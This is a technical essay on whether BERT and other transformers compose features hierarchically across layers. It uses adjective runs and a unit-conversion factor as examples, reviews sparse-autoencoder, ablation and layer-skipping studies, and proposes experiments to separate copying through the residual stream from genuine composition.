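Suppose the probes and the adjective factor all indicated that BERT first combines consecutive adjectives at layer 6. Layer 6 might use something that layers 1 to 5 computed, or it might use the word vectors, which remain available in the residual stream. Yun and colleagues favour the first reading, describing BERT's factors as a hierarchy in which the model slowly develops abstract information from the early layers. "Hierarchy" covers three different claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

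| Claim | Meaning for adjective runs | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order | BERT represents single adjectives at lower layers than runs | Onset layers for many patterns, ranked by a measure of simplicity that ignores layers |
| Composition | The unit for runs takes its input from lower units for adjectives, commas and the like | Removing the lower units weakens the unit for runs, and inserting them activates it |
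| Need for depth | A model with fewer layers could not detect runs | Shallower models fail after comparable training, or a proof shows that they must |

A model could detect single adjectives at layer 2 and runs of adjectives at layer 6 without layer 6 using anything computed at layer 2. Probes and layer-by-layer counts only give evidence about the order in which patterns appear, so they can't establish whether later layers build on earlier ones. Even if later layers do, the model may not need that much depth, because it may use five steps for something that could be done in two.

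### The parts of a unit conversion

The unit-conversion factor, number 13, is the most suggestive case of composition in BERT. At layer 4, the five contexts that Yun and colleagues show all contain a number in brackets, such as a history journal's issue number or a footballer's goal count. At layer 8, all five are unit conversions, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". They conclude that brackets and numbers trigger the factor first and that the full pattern develops from them over several layers.

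The contexts at layer 6 fit this account less well. All five are film credits with nested brackets, giving a film, a role and an actor, and none contains a number. If the factor were collecting the parts of a conversion, numbers should still matter at layer 6. Two of the five conversions at layer 8 also have nested brackets, so the factor may respond to brackets throughout and require measurements only at the end. Five contexts per layer are too few to decide between these accounts.

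Even a clear progression from brackets to conversions would have two possible explanations. Layers 7 and 8 might use the bracket signal to find conversions, or they might detect conversions from the words themselves and write the result along a direction that lower layers already use for brackets. The strongest contexts at each layer would look the same in both cases.

Yun and colleagues treat the details that stand out in the saliency map for factor 322, the biography factor, as mid-level parts of a high-level pattern. These details include the name, birth date and career. But the map assigns weights to words in the input, so it doesn't show whether the factor is built from other units inside the model. An obvious candidate for such a unit is factor 125, which responds to people introduced by name and career and is already reliable at layer 6. Yun and colleagues don't report whether removing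 it weakens the biography factor at higher layers.

### A graph of features in neighbouring layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for such links between units on a large scale. They used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer decoder, with one SAE of 24,576 features per layer. They ran ten million tokens through the model and compared every feature with every feature of the next layer, about six billion pairs in all. One of their measures was the ordinary correlation between two features' activations. Two others ask how often a lower feature $u$ and a higher feature $d$ are active together:

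$$\text{necessity}=P(u\text{ active}\mid d\text{ active}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=P(d\text{ active}\mid u\text{ active})$$

For these two measures, a feature counts as active on a token if it reaches at least 20 per cent of its highest activation.

Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through to the next layer if its correlation with some feature there is at least 0.95. They set this threshold by reading descriptions of feature pairs and judging whether the two descriptions meant the same thing. A feature for words about panic passes through six times in a row, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features at each layer lack a counterpart in the layer below or in the layer above, and this share rises to 80 per cent in the later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use and then drop them.

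Many of these "new" features may be artifacts of SAE training. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in more than half of their features, so we should expect many features to appear new where the model computes nothing new.

Balcells and colleagues also searched for features that behave like logic gates. They labelled a higher feature an AND gate if two lower neighbours each had a necessity of at least 0.999. For example, whenever a feature for Estonia is active, so are a lower feature for the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones. They labelled a higher feature an OR gate if two lower neighbours each had a sufficiency of at least 0.999. One example is a feature for "currently", which has two such neighbours for current states.

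These criteria test only half of what a gate does. Suppose the Estonia feature is active on 100 tokens, and both lower features are active on those 100 and on 900 others. The necessity criterion is fully met, but the Estonia feature is active on only 10 per cent of the tokens where both lower features are. An AND gate also needs a high value of $P(d\mid u_1\text{ and }u_2)$. The sufficiency criterion, in turn, doesn't check that an OR gate is inactive when both of its inputs are. The main examples concern single words or names (Estonia, lamb, "Life" and "currently"), so even if they are gates, we would learn little from them about how a model assembles a run of adjectives.

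### From correlation to construction

Two features can be active on the same tokens even if neither depends on the other. A layer 5 feature for adjective runs may correlate strongly with a layer 4 feature for adjectives because both get the word class from the layer 0 vectors. Removing the lower feature can test whether the higher one depends on it, but removing features one at a time isn't enough. The table gives the activation of a higher feature, normally 1, after the removal of two lower features, A and B.

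| How the higher feature works | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It needs both A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It uses the word vectors directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows differ only when both features are removed, a limit that Balcells and colleagues acknowledge. They removed one feature at a time, using pairs sampled across the whole range of similarity, and added back the part of the hidden state that the SAE did not reconstruct, so that nothing else changed. On average, more similar pairs showed larger effects, but the relation was weak enough that they describe their graph as primarily correlational.

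A large effect can also come from copying. The residual stream carries a lower feature's vector into the next layer unchanged, so removing the vector weakens any higher feature that points in a similar direction, even if the layer in between ignores it. Let $v$ be the removed vector, $w$ the direction along which the higher feature is measured, and $u(h)$ the update that the layer adds to a hidden state $h$. Setting normalisation and the feature's threshold aside, the change in the higher feature is

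$$\Delta=\underbrace{-\,w\cdot v}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{w\cdot\big(u(h-v)-u(h)\big)}_{\text{new computation}}$$

Only the second term is evidence of composition. If removing the lower feature reduces the higher one by 3 and $w\cdot v$ is also 3, the layer has only passed the feature on. The most strongly correlated pairs in the graph are pass-through features, so their copying term should be large. Copying may therefore explain much of why the effect grows with similarity.

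The same split would settle whether later layers build on earlier ones for factor 13. A researcher could remove the factor's direction from the hidden states of conversions after layer 6 and measure its activation at layer 8. The activation should fall by roughly the amount removed if layers 7 and 8 detect conversions without the bracket signal, and much further if they rely on it. Removing an equally strong but unrelated factor from the same sentences would show how much of the fall comes from general damage.

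### Why smooth curves are weak evidence

Yun and colleagues also point out that the importance curves change gradually from layer to layer. They take this as a sign that the model carries early features to the end with a slowly decaying weight and develops abstract ones step by step. The architecture supports the first inference, but the second is weaker because a curve can rise gradually without any step depending on the one before.

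If each of layers 4 to 8 detects runs of adjectives independently, from the word vectors, and adds 1 to the same direction, the factor's strength is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at these layers. A chain in which each layer strengthens what the previous one wrote could produce the same curve. A researcher can distinguish the two by deleting the direction from layer 4's output. Independent layers would still bring the factor to 4 at layer 8, but the chain would have nothing to strengthen, so the factor would stay at 0.

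The shared dictionary can also smooth a curve. Suppose the model represents runs equally strongly at every layer, but the direction it uses turns 20 degrees per layer. A factor that matches the direction at layer 8 has dot products of 0.17, 0.50, 0.77, 0.94 and 1 with the pattern at layers 4 to 8. The factor appears to grow even though the pattern's strength is constant. Competition between factors would alter these numbers, but the curve would still tend to rise gradually.

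The hidden states of different layers are also similar simply because each layer adds its update to the previous hidden state. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how similar they would be if the layers' updates were unrelated. Their measure is 0 for unrelated sets of hidden states and 1 for sets that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. If all updates have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with each other, the similarity of layers $\ell$ and $m$, with $\ell<m$, is $\ell/m$. Layers 8 and 9 thus have a similarity of 0.89 even though layer 9's update is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

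Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities into one number, the effective depth, which simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell,m}s_{\ell m}}$$

where $s_{\ell m}$ is the similarity of layers $\ell$ and $m$, and the sum covers all $L^2$ ordered pairs, including each layer with itself. The effective depth is thus the inverse of the average similarity. It equals $L$ if the hidden states at different layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. With unrelated updates it comes to $2L/(L+1)$, which is about 1.85 for a 12-layer model and stays below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen decoders they measured had even lower values, mostly because the updates of different layers resemble each other. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low value as a sign that a model wastes its layers.

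They didn't test encoders, and BERT's repeated normalisation departs from their simple sum. Their result also concerns whole hidden states, not single factors. Still, one should expect smoothness from the architecture, so a smooth importance curve isn't evidence that BERT builds adjective runs out of simpler patterns.

### One layer could be enough

The architecture allows a single layer to detect a run of adjectives. To construct such a layer, let $a_i$ be 1 if the vector of word $i$ marks it as an adjective and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i$ be 1 for a comma or "and" and 0 otherwise. Directions in the layer 0 vectors can encode both values, since they depend only on the word.

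One attention head looks at the previous position, which is possible because the model adds a vector for each position, and a second head looks two positions back. Together they copy $c_{i-1}$, $a_{i-1}$ and $a_{i-2}$ into unused dimensions of the hidden state of word $i$. Two feed-forward neurons then compute

$$n_{\text{stacked}}=\max(0,\;a_i+a_{i-1}-1),\qquad n_{\text{list}}=\max(0,\;a_i+c_{i-1}+a_{i-2}-2)$$

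The neuron for stacked adjectives gives $1+1-1=1$ at "red" in "a big red ball". The neuron for lists gives $1+1+1-2=1$ at "lively" in "zany, lively". The list neuron stays inactive at "lively" in "the show, lively throughout" because the word two positions back is a noun, which makes the sum 0. Attention weights can't be exactly 1, but a slightly lower threshold makes up for this.

The construction fails for some adjective sequences. "Light" and "rock" are adjectives only in certain contexts, rare words can span several tokens, and adverbs can separate the adjectives, as in "fun and sometimes downright silly". More attention heads could handle some of these cases, and a second or third layer could first determine the word class. Most pairs don't need these additions because the layer 0 vector usually identifies a word's class, as Tenney and colleagues' probes showed.

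Layer 1 or 2 could thus detect many adjective runs, but the adjective factor in BERT becomes reliable between layers 4 and 8. This gap results from training, because BERT's objective depends on how well the model recovers hidden words at the final layer and doesn't favour representing a pattern as early as possible. Lower layers also use their limited number of neurons for other computations, so extra depth may help with adjective runs even if a single run doesn't require it.

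To test whether depth is needed, a researcher could train versions of BERT with one, two, four and twelve layers on the same text, then give them the controlled sentences that vary the adjective run, tone and genre. If the two-layer model distinguished runs of adjectives from single adjectives as well as the twelve-layer model did, the extra layers would be unnecessary for this pattern. If it didn't, testing a wider two-layer model would show whether the problem was too few layers or too few neurons.

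### Removing features at different depths

No published ablation covers the adjective factor, but Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed much simpler features at every depth of several decoders. Each of these features responds to one vocabulary item and its variants. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its vector from the hidden state and measured the change in the model's score for predicting that word. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activations. Removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE collection.

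In Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, removing features lowered the word's score by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early features disrupted the layers above about seven times as much as removing late ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features influence the layers that follow, while late ones shape the output directly.

This pattern is compatible with composition but doesn't establish it. Cho and colleagues measured the disruption by converting the hidden states of later layers into word scores with the model's output matrix. A vector removed at layer 3 is missing from every later sum, so the scores can change at layer 10 even if no layer in between has used it. Early removals also have more layers left to affect, since in a 26-layer model a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers above it and one in the last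 quarter only two or three. If the total adds up the disruption over all these layers, this difference could account for much of the ratio.

The results also depend on the SAE. With Gemma Scope and a second collection for the Gemma models, removals at 92 to 100 per cent of layers affected at least one later layer. With the Llama Scope SAEs, the figure was 31 to 34 per cent, and in 96 to 98 per cent of cases the word stayed close to its earlier rank among the model's predictions. The Llama Scope results come from other models, so both the model and the SAE could contribute to the difference. But the two Gemma collections also produced effects of different sizes on the same models. A researcher who removes a feature for adjective runs and finds no effect should therefore repeat the test with another SAE. Cho and colleagues leave features for several tokens to future work.

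### Skipping whole layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, avoided the copying problem by measuring what later layers write instead of what they receive. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, then ran it again without one layer. If $u_\ell$ is the normal update of a later layer and $\bar u_\ell$ its update after the skip, the effect is

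$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell-\bar u_\ell\rVert}{\lVert u_\ell\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that the later layer writes the same vector as before. The formula doesn't include vectors that the residual stream only carries forward.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of later layers considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did, although the late layers were just as important for the prediction at the current token. Skipping layers in the second half hardly affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues infer that layers in the first half integrate information and may build on each other, while those in the second half make largely independent corrections to the next-word prediction. They took the largest effect over all tokens and problems, so the results show how strong the influence can be rather than its typical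 strength.

A further test removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread through the layers in between. The effect stood out for certain pairs of layers, which were often not adjacent. A graph that links only adjacent layers, like the one for GPT-2, would show such a connection only if the feature also had a counterpart in each layer between them. These pairs are the best evidence of composition so far, but the test doesn't identify the patterns that pass between them.

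If models assembled complex results layer by layer, they should use later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this for questions that require several facts in sequence or for maths problems of increasing difficulty. They also trained linear maps from each layer of a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of a 48-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture doesn't explain why large models lack this pattern.

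*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It located the point where layers stop mostly erasing what is in the residual stream and start mostly strengthening it. On a test of everyday language understanding, this point fell at 56 to 69 per cent of the depth at every model size, and harder tasks didn't shift it consistently. But the boundary depends on the measure: in the 32-billion-parameter base model, it lies at 69 per cent by this criterion and at 95 or 97 per cent when defined as the point where the intermediate prediction begins to resemble the final one.

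The late layers also matter for the output. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models stop at an intermediate layer once its output was close enough to the last layer's. This test relied on knowing the final output, which a real system wouldn't know in advance. With an accuracy loss of about five points at most on a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7 per cent of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.2 per cent. Newer models tend to have less redundancy, though there are exceptions such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which could skip 7.3 per cent. These results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, because a layer can be essential for predicting the next word even if later layers don't build on its output.

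If BERT worked like Llama, the adjective factor's growth up to layer 6 would fall in the first half of the network, where layers build on each other, and its growth from layer 6 to layer 8 would fall in the second half. But BERT may not work like Llama, because it learns to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next word. LLaDA, a newer language model, is trained in a similar way to BERT. According to *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), the layers LLaDA can best do without are mostly in the first 40 to 60 per cent of the network, whereas in Llama those layers had the greatest influence on later computation. Csordás and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat on BERT, which has only twelve layers to skip, using runs of adjectives instead of maths problems.

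### Where the idea of a hierarchy comes from

Yun and colleagues compare their findings with Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 visualisations of convolutional image networks, where low layers typically respond to edges, colours and textures, and high layers to objects. But the design of convolutional networks builds in composition and some need for depth, for reasons that don't apply to transformers. Each filter covers only a small patch of the layer below. With filters three pixels wide and no reduction of the image between layers, a unit in layer $n$ depends on a patch $2n+1$ pixels across, so no unit below layer 10 can respond to a pattern 21 pixels wide as a whole. In a network without skip connections, each layer also receives only the previous layer's output.

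Transformers for images have neither restriction, since attention connects distant parts of an image at once and the residual stream lets later layers use early information. They still show a broad progression from simple to more meaningful features. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied how this progression develops in a small 12-layer model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained separate SAEs on each layer at many points during the model's training. For each feature, they tracked the layers where it, or one with a similar activation profile, was easiest to detect.

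Some features moved to a different layer during training, mostly early on and mostly to lower layers. At any layer and training stage, at most 4 per cent of features moved up by more than one layer. Features moved down by about 2.5 layers on average where movement was strongest. The architecture did not change during training, so a feature that moved from layer 6 to layer 4 did not require six layers.

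Järve and colleagues relate the long lifetime of their early-layer features to Yun and colleagues' remark that BERT carries early features to the end of the network. But Järve and colleagues measure lifetime in passes through the training data, while Yun and colleagues' remark is about the layers of a finished model. Järve and colleagues also studied only one small architecture, and only the vector that summarises the whole image. Their method would still suit the adjective factor well. Suppose a researcher trained a new BERT, saved it at regular intervals and found that the layer where adjective runs first appear moved from 8 to 5 during training. The onset at layer 8 would then reflect unfinished training rather than the difficulty of the pattern.
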